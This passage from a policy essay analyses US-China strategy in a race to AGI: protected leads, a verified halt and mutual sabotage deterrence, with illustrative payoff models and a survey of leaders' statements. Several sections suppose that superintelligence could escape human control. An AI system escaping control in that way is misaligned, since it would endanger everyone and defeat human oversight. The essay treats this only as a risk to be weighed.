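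In a more ambitious version of the protected lead, the US government runs the race itself. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this the US National Project and trace it to scenarios by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. The government would develop advanced AI before anyone else and then take control of its development worldwide. In one possible ending, which Barnett and Scher compare to a story in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, the United States uses a strong military lead to make other countries join agreements. Those countries would be joining after the United States had won, with little choice about the terms.

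A protected lead combines Mueller's protection and threats with almost no reassurance. It is meant to make sabotage hopeless and war terrifying. Its supporters think being first matters enormously, so they don't try to persuade a rival that it matters less. Wildeford and Delaney note that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if so, the strategy could work. But the more firmly Chinese leaders believe that the loser will be subjugated for good, the less a threat of war adds to the harm they already expect. The strategy therefore works best against a rival that places less importance on being first than its supporters do.

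Threatening massive retaliation is a poor way to deter minor sabotage. If a training run failed for unclear reasons, the US president would have to consider starting a war over what might have been a software fault. China could keep each act of sabotage too small for the threat to be believable, and a series of small delays might be enough for it to catch up. A threat of smaller responses would be more credible but less frightening to a state that expects defeat.

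Restrictions on staff, duplicated facilities and tighter control of information all slow research. Mueller observes that the more valuable a state thinks it is to develop AGI first, the more serious any obstacle to its progress will seem. The government with the strongest reason to protect its lead is therefore also the most tempted to cut corners on security. Burying a data centre would not stop a spy from copying the model inside it, and a lead that a rival can copy is hard to turn into permanent victory. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to.

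*Against Racing to AGI* raises a more basic objection, that winning may not bring complete domination over the losers. The winner would then have run the risks of the race, including nuclear instability, for a much smaller gain. Barnett and Scher list seven things that have to go well. The United States must keep its lead, keep dangerous AI from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, avoid losing control of its AI, turn its advantage into a decisive one, and prevent anyone from abusing the resulting power at home. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of going well, a figure chosen only for illustration and perhaps too high, all seven would go well only about one time in five.

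Wildeford and Delaney call the protected lead risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks strong coordination over red lines and escalation ladders. The comparison is fair for the minimal form of MAIM.

### A verified halt

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that moved most of its effort from technical research to policy and public communication in 2023 and 2024. They think superintelligence built any time soon would probably escape human control and cause human extinction. On this view, neither Washington nor Beijing can win the race, because the first to build superintelligence would probably destroy itself along with everyone else.

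Barnett and Scher distinguish the ability to stop frontier AI development from the decision to stop it. An "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional machinery governments would need to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. A "Halt" is a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that would last, possibly for decades, until scientists had good reason to believe they could continue safely. Barnett and Scher admit that a Halt is not politically feasible now. They argue that governments should build the Off Switch anyway, since even people who doubt that AI will escape control have reasons to want it, including terrorism and the risk of war.

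They argue for this path by comparing four possible worlds. In "Light-Touch", companies continue to develop AI with little government involvement. "Threat of Sabotage" is a world like the one Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

| World | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
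| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who favour the Halt, and the low figures in the top row assume that governments manage to establish one. Still, they rate Threat of Sabotage better than the US National Project on two risks and worse on none. They like that Threat of Sabotage would slow AI development and need little cooperation, but dislike its potential for escalation and its uncertain stability.

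The stability of a Threat of Sabotage regime depends on what Barnett and Scher call breakout time, the time a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Rivals must be able to detect the advance and respond within that time. If breakout takes twelve months, detection takes four and an effective response takes three, the standoff can hold. If better algorithms shorten breakout to five months, the response comes too late, even if rivals detect and respond as quickly as before. States could lengthen breakout by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. Barnett and Scher say that with enough monitoring and dismantling, the regime comes to resemble a global Off Switch.

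They also doubt that governments could keep sabotaging each other indefinitely, because every attack teaches the victim about its weaknesses and the remaining methods may eventually run out. They would be dissatisfied even with a stable standoff, because the United States and China could stop fearing each other and still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons.

A halt is hardest to sustain with a rival that expects the first to reach AGI to win, because cheating brings the largest gain when everyone else has stopped. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the rival thinks superintelligence is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each government values winning at 100, losing at minus 100, an agreed halt at 0, and losing control of AI at minus 1,000. If there is a 5 per cent chance of losing control, an open race with even odds is worth minus 50 to each, so both prefer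 the halt. But a government that cheats alone and is otherwise certain to win can expect a gain of 45. If the chance of losing control is 10 per cent, that government can expect a loss of 10, so it has no reason to cheat even if nobody would catch it. A rival can therefore believe that the first wins and still honour a halt if it fears losing control enough, but a halt with a rival that fears it less needs inspectors.

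RAND's Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds a similar pattern in a more formal model of the United States and China. He begins with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the two states end up sabotaging each other. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes worsens the outcome. When Root adds accumulating dangers such as misuse and loss of control, cooperation can become possible. He means cooperation to prevent proliferation, which would require much less of governments than a halt, and his results depend on the payoffs he gives the players.

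Hendrycks and colleagues object that a treaty with no force behind it would be ineffective. This is a serious problem for a simple promise to stop, because a government gains the most by being the only one to break it. Barnett and Scher, however, want the Off Switch to include the means of enforcing restrictions, and they expect an international agreement could turn back into a Threat of Sabotage if one side caught the other cheating. Sabotage would then be the penalty for breaking the treaty. The two positions differ mainly over what should come first, and over whether to halt all AI progress or only stop short of an intelligence recursion.

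### Exposed or protected projects

Some kinds of resilience are compatible with all of these strategies. Stronger hospitals and power grids threaten nobody, and Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI projects to be secure against terrorists. The strategies differ on whether to protect frontier projects from another great power. MAIM requires governments to leave these projects exposed, while Mazarr, Frelinger, Mueller and supporters of a protected lead want to make them harder to disable. Mueller concludes that "one cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure". Barnett and Scher are closer to MAIM on this point, since a halt requires projects that outsiders can inspect and stop. They ask what a "palatable and viable version" of placing bombs under each other's data centres would be.

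Nuclear history supports both sides, because mutual assured destruction required states to protect their missile submarines but leave their cities without a missile shield. Mazarr treats AI projects like the submarines, which an attacker must not be able to destroy. Hendrycks and colleagues treat them more like the missile shield, which could let a state escape its rival's deterrent.

If AI improves gradually, the comparison with submarines is more convincing, because a protected project lets its owner keep up and gives its rival little reason to strike. But if an intelligence recursion can produce a decisive advantage, protecting a project also protects the route to that advantage. The two governments might also adopt different strategies. The United States could bury a data centre to discourage China from attacking it, while Chinese planners, expecting the first to reach AGI to win, could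 conclude that they had to attack before the protection was complete.

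## Can threats restrain states that expect the first to win?

Vulnerability to sabotage restrains the owner of an AI project only if the owner would rather hold back than risk the sabotage. A small model can show when that is likely. Its numbers are all invented to illustrate the logic of the threat and do not estimate how Washington or Beijing would behave.

### The temptation to race

Suppose a state can either hold back or bid for superintelligence. Holding back is worth 0, and a successful bid is worth V. If a rival stops the bid, the state loses the project, which it would also have lacked had it held back. It suffers some further harm as well, h, which might be wrecked equipment, a blackout or the start of a war. Let q be the chance that the rival detects the bid and stops it. (The encyclopedia article *Deterrence theory* uses q for the opposite, the challenger's chance of success.)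 On average, the bid is worth (1 − q) × V − q × h. The state holds back if that is less than 0, which means

q > V / (V + h)

Suppose h, the harm a state suffers if its bid is stopped, is 10. To deter a state that values winning at 10, a rival must be able to stop more than half of all bids. The threshold rises to about 91 per cent if the state values winning at 100, and to about 99 per cent if it values winning at 1,000. A rival that could stop 95 per cent of bids would therefore deter a state that valued winning at 100, but not one that valued it at 1,000.

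A state that believes the first to reach AGI wins will place a very large value (V) on getting there first, whether or not the belief is true. This assumes the state is also confident it can control the winning AI, since fear of losing control would lower V.

### When sabotage costs no more than stopping

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) objects that halting would leave a state about as badly off as being sabotaged, which implies that h is close to 0. If h is 0, the threshold is V / V, or 1, so only certain failure would deter the state, even if the prize is small, because trying and failing would leave it no worse off than halting.

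The threat of mild sabotage does little to restrain a state that expects the first to win. If a rival secretly ruins a training run, the state loses some months and some electricity, and can start again. The threat of destroying a data centre is a stronger deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter only an intelligence recursion, so a state that held back could still use its chips to serve customers and do ordinary research, which it could not do if its data centre were destroyed. Holding back before the project starts also saves the money it would have cost.

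Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats to affect a determined racer through the cost of hardening, delay, safer methods and further escalation, each of which changes a different part of the calculation. Suppose V is 100, h is 0 and the rival stops four out of five bids. A bid is then worth 20.

States harden projects because they expect it to work. If spending 10 on hardening cut the rival's chance of stopping the bid from 0.8 to 0.6, the bid's value after that expense would rise from 20 to 30, and the state would be keener to race. Hardening that achieved nothing would make the bid pointless if it cost more than 20. Delay reduces V, at least for a state that cares about being first, because a rival may catch up.

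The point about safer methods is the most promising of the four. Holding back is worth 0 only if the state gains nothing from it. If a slower approach, with people still directing the research, is worth 25, the state will prefer it to a recursion worth 20, and no punishment is needed. However, a government that expects the first to reach AGI to win will put a low value on a slower approach unless it is confident that its rival has slowed down too.

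Escalation raises h directly, and in this example h would have to exceed 25. So Hendrycks and Khoja have given good reasons to think that a racing state would usually have something more to lose, though they have not shown that a state with nothing more to lose would hold back. Whether a racing state would lose enough to hold back depends on how far its rival is willing to go.

### The saboteur's side

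The rival should sabotage the other state's project when s × L is greater than E, where L is the rival's loss if the other state wins, s is the chance that sabotage prevents that win, and E is the harm to the rival from retaliation, diplomatic damage and the risk of war. If s is 0.8, a government that expects to lose 10 will accept harm of up to 8, and one that expects to lose 100 will accept up to 80.

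Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that states would attack, most of which affect one of these terms. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and will probably dismiss it as science fiction, which keeps L low. Cyberattacks might fail, which lowers s. Both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless, because E would be so high. Mazarr says the basic threat "just isn't credible", since he thinks neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, and the loss from a nuclear war is 1,000, a government would have to expect a loss of more than 1,250 before it acted.

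But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government might take a similar risk to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AIs were visibly improving themselves. The belief that the first wins would make L large enough for a government to take that risk. But if the rival government shares this belief, the threat is less effective because V is also larger.

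The leading state can try to lower its rival's L. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other nations, because adversaries who see American AI as a severe threat are more likely to take extreme preventive action. In the model, a convincing demonstration might lower China's L from 100 to 10, and a missile strike would then no longer be worthwhile for China. This would make the United States safer from attack, but also freer to continue its AGI project.

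Barnett and Scher say that a standoff is stable only if each side has enough visibility and enough capability for sabotage. If a state would detect 90 per cent of bids, could stop 80 per cent of those it detected and always acted on what it found, q, the chance of stopping a bid, would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A rival that valued winning at 100 would then hold back only if h were greater than about 39. If the rival thought the state had only an even chance of acting, q would fall to 0.36 and h would have to exceed 178. Nobody knows the real figures, which depend on how well governments can see into each other's laboratories and how quickly a damaged project recovers.

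Suppose sabotage harms both sides equally, as a small war might. With V and L both at 100, sabotage that harms each side by less than 39 is too mild to deter, and sabotage that harms each side by more than 80 is too painful for anyone to carry out. Anything in between can work. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, thought a state could make a threat in this range by creating a risk of disaster instead of promising one. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recalls Schelling's picture of two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, but either can behave in ways that make an accidental fire more likely. A cyberattack with a 5 per cent chance of leading to a war that harmed each side by 1,000 would have an expected harm of 50, which is within the range. But every time a state carried out such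 an attack, it would run a one in twenty chance of war.

The remote data centres and contained attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would reduce that danger, but also h. Sabotage that harmed each side by only 5 would be easy to threaten, but with q at 0.72 it would deter only states that valued winning at less than about 13. To deter a state that valued winning at 100, the rival would have to stop more than 95 per cent of bids. Contained sabotage therefore has to work by denial, and it restrains a state that expects the first to win only if it almost never fails.

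### Fear that the rival is cheating

So far, a state that holds back gets a payoff of 0. A government that distrusts its rival will expect worse, because the rival might carry on in secret and win. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

Let r be the chance that the rival secretly races and wins while the state holds back, and suppose that a state whose own bid has failed runs the same risk. A successful bid then brings the prize and removes the danger of losing, so the state compares the threat with V + r × L. With V and L at 100 and q at 0.72, h has to exceed 39 if the state does not fear cheating and 47 if r is 0.2. If the state is sure that its rival will cheat and win, h has to exceed 78. The rival would be willing to bear at most 80, so complete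 distrust leaves little room for sabotage that is harsh enough to deter but not too painful to threaten.

The ability to sabotage also helps each government hold back, because it could act if the other did not. This is perhaps the best argument for making the threat mutual. A state that can stop 72 per cent of its rival's bids does not have to trust its rival. Even if the state is certain that the rival will cheat, r is only 0.28, and the harm needed to keep the state from racing falls from 78 to 50.

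*Against Racing to AGI* reaches a related conclusion without relying on sabotage. It lists four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it brings a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that someone else is racing or likely to. Racing might be justified if the opponent were certain to race, but no government can be certain of that, and its own behaviour affects what the opponent does.

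### Who holds the belief

The United States and China may disagree about whether the first to reach AGI will win. The leader is the state that is ahead and might make a bid, and the follower is the state that might sabotage that bid. Suppose a government puts its stake at 100 if it expects the first to win, and at 10 if it does not. The two states' beliefs then give four combinations, all with q at 0.72, no fear of cheating, and sabotage that harms both sides equally.

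| Who believes that the first wins | Harm needed to deter the leader | Most the follower would bear | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | More than 39 | 80 | Only severe sabotage deters |
| Only the leader | More than 39 | 8 | The leader races |
| Only the follower | More than 4 | 80 | The leader holds back easily |
| Neither | More than 4 | 8 | Mild sabotage deters |

If neither government expects the first to reach AGI to win, the leader has little to gain and the follower has little to fear, so the two can manage their rivalry with small threats.

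If only the follower believes that the first to reach AGI will win, deterrence is in theory at its strongest, because the follower has a strong reason to carry out its threat and the leader has little reason to race ahead. But the leader may not understand the threat. A government that regards its largest training run as a commercial project will not expect anyone to bomb it, and may cross the follower's red line without noticing. Telling the leader about the red line in advance, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would help most in this case, because the leader would lose little by respecting it.

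If only the leader believes that the first to reach AGI will win, the follower would not be willing to carry out any threat big enough to stop the race. There may be no crisis for some time, since the follower is not worried. But the follower may change its mind when it sees what the leader's AI can do. Its stake would then jump from 10 to 100, after the leader had invested heavily and grown used to ignoring the threat.

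When both governments expect the first to reach AGI to win, deterrence can work on these numbers, but only through sabotage severe enough to carry a real risk of war. It also fails if each government keeps its belief secret. A leader that thinks its rival expects AGI to be only a useful office tool will doubt that the rival would act. If the leader puts the chance of action at one half, h has to exceed 178, far more than the follower would bear, so the leader races and only then learns that the follower was willing to act.

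A follower could prevent this by saying openly that it thinks the first to reach AGI will win. The leader would then take the threat seriously but also conclude that the follower would like to race. In the model, the first effect is larger. The harm needed falls from 178 to 39 because the leader now expects action, and rises to 50 if the leader also expects the follower to cheat whenever it can. So a private belief that the first wins is more dangerous to this kind of deterrence than a declared one, provided that each side can stop most of the other's bids. However, a government that did not hold the belief could declare it anyway to make its threats more frightening, and its rival would know that.

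### What published games add

Most published models of the race leave out sabotage. They cover whether two countries would hold back if nobody punished them, so they describe the pressure to race that a threat would have to overcome.

Supporters of racing usually assume a prisoner's dilemma. *Against Racing to AGI* gives it payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 each if neither races, 2 each if both do, and 0 for being the only one to hold back. Only the ranking of these payoffs matters. To remove the dilemma, a threat must at least make racing alone worse than holding back together.

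Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when the race has this form. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If one country accelerates and the other does not, the slower one still has a chance x, below one half, of arriving first. If either accelerates, both suffer a cost c, which stands for shared dangers such as losing control of AI, misuse or war. Racing is the better choice regardless of what the other does when

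(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A − B is 100 and x is 0.2, so the left side is 30. If c is 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 40, they are in a coordination game, in which each does best by doing what the other does. Holding back together and racing together are then both stable, although racing leaves both worse off.

Suppose the model also includes a penalty, such as sabotage, that falls only on a country that accelerates. With c at 20, an expected penalty of more than 10 would turn the dilemma into a coordination game. A penalty of more than 30 would make holding back the better choice even if the other country raced. No amount of shared danger can do that, because once one country has accelerated, the other faces the danger whether or not it holds back. If the countries thought that AGI would settle everything and put A − B at 1,000, the two thresholds would rise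 to 280 and 300.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. In one version, both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If ordinary AI earns them the same at either pace, restraint survives only if c exceeds the reward for racing alone multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. With c at 20, that chance must be below two in three if the reward is 30, and below about 7 per cent if the reward is 300. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. A government that thinks winning is everything could still honour an agreement if its rival would catch it cheating within weeks, but not if the rival would need a year and AGI might arrive first.

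All of this assumes that both countries assess the risks and rewards identically. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions as one of their model's limits. They also assume that second place is worth something, but a government that feared subjugation would reject that assumption.

Other writers think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argued in Fortune (2026) that AI competition is more like a stag hunt, a coordination game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. In their view, part of the benefit of cooperation is avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that begins because one side overestimates the threat from the other. Martin and Kelly (2026) contend in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In *A Model for Governing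 the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

These claims are right for governments that fear accidents more than they want to win. In a stag hunt, each hunter prefers hunting together to hunting alone, so each needs only assurance that the other will cooperate, which verification can provide. A government that expects the first state to reach AGI to win would rather race alone than have both sides hold back. If verification confirmed that its rival was keeping the agreement, it would know that this was the best time to break it. Inspections help with such a government when they lead to a penalty, or when they would expose cheating early enough for the rival to catch up.

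*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, separates building nuclear weapons from using them. Building is a prisoner's dilemma. If it costs 1 and a country that builds alone can take 2 from its rival, that country gains 1, but if both build, each loses 1. Using the weapons once both sides have them is closer to a stag hunt, since neither wants to fire if the other will not. Nuclear deterrence worked on the problem of use, while a bid for superintelligence resembles the problem of building, so the nuclear precedent is less encouraging for MAIM than it first appears.

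The same post describes a bleaker case, called "Deadlock", in which both countries prefer racing each other to pausing together because they value winning more than they fear losing and think catastrophe very unlikely. Suppose the payoff is 150 for winning, −100 for losing and −1,000 for losing control of AI. If each side has an even chance of winning, it prefers the race as long as it puts the chance of losing control below about 2.4 per cent. An agreement would then offer neither side anything it wanted, and only a threat could slow them down.

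Kluth compares the race to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Restraint is possible in Chicken because a crash is the worst outcome for both drivers, so each would swerve if sure that the other would not. Wildeford and Delaney state the same condition when they say that the United States must prefer slowing down to a war with China. But a government that expects defeat to mean permanent subjugation may consider a crash no worse than swerving. It would then have no reason to swerve, so expecting the first to win can turn Chicken into a prisoner's dilemma.

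Some critics go further and treat the prize as potentially infinite, so that no finite punishment could deter a bid. The arithmetic is correct, but a state that holds back today and keeps even a small chance of winning later also has an infinite expected payoff, so the model cannot rank the two choices. A rival that feared an infinite loss would likewise accept any finite loss to prevent it. Leaders who weigh budgets and elections against AI do not behave as if any outcome were infinitely valuable, so the large finite numbers are a better guide.

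Root's model, unlike most of the others, includes sabotage, and the mutual sabotage it predicts points to a different weakness in deterrence. A threat restrains a state only if holding back makes it safer. Suppose that a state that held back still had a 22 per cent chance of suffering the same sabotage, because its rival misread an ordinary data centre or simply wanted to slow it down. With V at 100 and q at 0.72, the harm needed to deter it would rise from 39 to 56. If the chance rose to 72 per cent, no harm would be enough, since the state would face the same risk of attack whether it raced or not.

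## What do American and Chinese leaders believe about being first?

Whether the threat of sabotage could restrain Washington or Beijing depends heavily on which of them expects the first to reach AGI to win. Leaders on both sides often talk about AI, but their public statements mainly show what they want an audience to hear, and governments with quite different beliefs can adopt the same policy. It is fairly clear how the two governments talked about AI in 2026, but much less clear what their leaders expected to happen.

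### Washington

Donald Trump has come close to saying outright that the first country to reach AGI wins. In Ireland on 13 September 2026, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He repeated the line in capitals on social media the next day. At a White House event later that month, he said that the race would have only a winner and a loser, and doubted that anyone could take second place, according to MK.ru's *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026).

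These remarks express only part of the belief that the first to reach AGI wins. Trump did not say what the winner would gain, how long the victory would last or what would count as winning, and he spoke of AI in general, not AGI. His claim in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States is the "world leader in superintelligence" is no clearer, because his administration uses that word for ordinary AI. In the same speech, quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he called the technology the greatest transformation since the Industrial Revolution. Britain industrialised first and gained enormous power, but other countries caught up within a century, so the comparison fits a long contest better than a sudden and permanent victory.

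Trump also had a reason to use the slogan even if he expected AI to bring only ordinary commercial and military advantages, because he was resisting demands for regulation. AI had become a major issue in an election year, and the day before he spoke in Ireland, Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. In the post with the capitals, Trump also accused critics of AI and data centres of a "sick conspiracy" that served only Chinese interests, according to Anews' *Trump says US has vast regulatory power over AI firms* (2026).

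Members of Congress made similar arguments that month. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said that rushing regulations into law would make the United States "lose the race to China", and Senator Ted Cruz, who said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Either man could have said this without believing that the race ends at AGI. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told CBS News that the American government considers AI risky, but that its main concern about China is technological competition.

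Amodei wants a lead for a different reason. He argued that the United States and its partners should keep the lead of democracies over autocracies "as large as possible" because this would give them the "breathing room" to slow down safely. On this view, a lead is valuable even if nobody can win permanently. However, a rival cannot easily tell whether a government wants a large lead in order to be careful or to dominate.

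Official US strategy is closer to a contest over markets. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, the White House predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Those benefits are large, but they would grow with the number of customers and allies using American AI, and the country in second place could still get some of them.

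American actions are consistent with a belief that the first to reach AGI will win, but also with a desire to protect an ordinary military and industrial advantage. Washington restricts exports of advanced chips to China on national security grounds. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

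Other actions suggest a weaker belief. The US government leaves frontier development largely to private companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A government that believed its survival depended on the race would probably control development more tightly and share less, although methods of testing a model reveal little about how to build one.

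### Beijing

Chinese leaders describe AI mainly as a technology to spread through the economy. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his address in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026) compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and called it a new engine of world economic growth. He encouraged open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, and promised developing countries training and technology. He also linked China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2026, to its AI Plus Initiative. The initiative applies AI in industry, farming, healthcare, education, transport and public services (The Nation, *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan*, 2026).

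The Nation also reports that, according to information released before the conference, more than 80 per cent of major Chinese industries had already adopted AI. The figure depends on what counts as adoption, but its publication suggests that Chinese officials want to be seen as winning the race to adopt AI.

Xi's language also suits China's position. He said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and objected to governments that place their own security above that of others. Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) reports these remarks alongside the American chip restrictions and quotes the analyst Poe Zhao, who thinks the United States has a clear lead in advanced chips and computing infrastructure. A country that is behind and cannot buy the best chips benefits when others share their technology, so a Chinese leader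 who secretly feared that American AGI would end his country's independence would have good reason to give the same speech.

Xi has been more direct about the risk of losing control of AI, which he warned about in June and again in July. On 19 November he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, which cites China's state news agency. If he means this, he has a reason to value a Chinese victory less. But he could think that only careless countries lose control.

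The Chinese government nevertheless rejects calls to slow down, which Wang said it sees as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. When Amodei proposed keeping a large lead over autocracies, the foreign ministry replied on 14 September that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the governance of AI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown might not be the right way to approach Chinese companies and officials. If Beijing expected the United States to win permanently within a few years, it should welcome a slowdown it could verify. Its refusal fits better with a government that expects to catch up, or that thinks Washington would use an agreement to freeze the present gap.

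Mazarr gives the most direct account of elite opinion in China. He writes that most reports agree that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They expect a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and in which open-source models, despite being less powerful, have a long-term advantage in winning users around the world. Mazarr names none of these reports, so the claim depends on his reading of them. Experts may also disagree with the leaders they advise, and not all of them regard AI as an ordinary technology. Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, wrote that the danger of human extinction from AI was "growing by the day", though he was worried about AI itself rather than an American victory.

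Chinese actions do not settle the matter either. The state invests in chips, models and consumer products, and in 2025 it restricted exports of rare earth metals, which chipmakers need. One would expect such broad investment from a government that cares about adoption, but it would also help one quietly trying to reach AGI first, because that project would need the same chips.

Hendrycks said in March 2025 that he did not think Beijing was paying attention to MAIM. None of the Chinese remarks described above sets a red line for American AI research or threatens a response if a laboratory crosses one. Chinese planners may still have considered sabotage, since governments rarely announce covert action in advance. But a threat would not deter an American government that did not know about it.

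### If only Washington expects a winner

If each government believes roughly what it says, Washington expects the race to AGI to have a winner and a loser, while Beijing expects a long contest over adoption. China would then have little reason to threaten sabotage, and the United States would race ahead facing little threat.

Beijing might even prefer American projects to continue. Mueller suggests that China could be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first because it expects to put the technology to better use. Its priority would then be to spy on American research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders think stopping an American project would spare them a loss of 10, but that copying its results would bring them a gain of 20. Sabotage would leave them 10 worse off than letting the project continue, even if it always succeeded, took no resources and carried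 no risk of war. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control and use AGI that belonged to a private laboratory.

Chinese leaders might accept that superintelligence could be decisive and still not change course. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a government must also be confident enough to attack an activity that the rest of the world regards as legitimate, and must reach that confidence in time. They think the United States could gain a decisive advantage simply because China failed to understand what was happening, in which case MAIM would fail even though no one had defied it.

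The United States might be the more dangerous of the two in this situation. Mueller notes that a state that already has AGI could attack others to preserve its advantage. An American president who believed coming second meant losing would be tempted to do this if a Chinese laboratory caught up. Chinese leaders who saw their laboratory as part of an industrial policy might not expect an attack.

Beijing's view could change, possibly because of what American leaders say. Mazarr thinks a single, profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could force one or both sides to confront the possibility of strategic defeat. Even without such a threshold, Chinese officials who take literally Trump's remark that the race has only a winner and a loser must assume that he intends China to lose. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces.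 He admits that the American government has relatively little influence over such claims, because AI companies have strong reasons to make dramatic ones that attract investors.

### The case that the first wins

Leaders who hold the belief might be right. Mueller lists four powers that advocates have claimed AGI could give a state: military and cyber power that no other state could withstand, defences that even a large nuclear attack could not penetrate, explosive economic growth, and tools to manipulate a rival's political system. If one country had all four while its rivals had none, it could do more or less what it liked.

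If AI research compounds, only one country might have the powers AGI brings, and those powers could reinforce each other. Better cyberattacks would let the leader slow its rival's research, and faster economic growth would pay for more weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, who have doubts about this reasoning, describe its end point as a position in which even nuclear-armed adversaries could not mount significant resistance.

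For this to happen, AI would have to overcome nuclear weapons. Fearon considers several ways it might, including penetrating the systems that control an enemy's weapons, manipulating the people who operate them, and building a perfect missile shield. He expects a cyberattack on an enemy's communications to have only temporary effects, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Someone who believes AI could overcome nuclear weapons can reply that no method has to work perfectly by itself, because a temporary failure might last long enough for a strike, and a shield would then have to stop only the few missiles that survived.

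### Why a nuclear power is hard to defeat

Fearon replies that very few missiles have to get through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 300 warheads. Its enemy can destroy 99 out of every 100 before launch and shoot down nine out of ten of the rest. Each warhead then has a one in 1,000 chance of reaching its target. If these chances are independent, there is about a 26 per cent chance that at least one warhead gets through, and few leaders would accept those odds of losing a major city.

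If superintelligence cut the failures at each stage by another factor of ten, the risk would fall to about 0.3 per cent. The first calculation will not persuade someone who expects superintelligence to achieve this. Fearon's more important point is that nobody could know which figure was right, because nobody could test the plan. The estimate would have to come from simulations full of assumptions. A leader would be risking the country's cities on an untested prediction, perhaps one made by the AI itself.

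He thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. The other side could use missiles that change course unpredictably or deliver its weapons by other means. It would not need AGI to do most of this.

A state that cannot safely disarm a nuclear rival cannot safely invade it or force it to give up something vital. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison. In an earlier age it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power. Yet Washington, despite its advantage in warheads, soldiers and wealth, has been unable to make the Kim family stop developing nuclear weapons. An AI boom that made the United States several times richer would only increase an advantage that already brings it little influence there.

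Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. If the United States used AGI to demand that the Chinese Communist Party give up power, the party would care far more than Washington and could raise the risk until Washington backed down.

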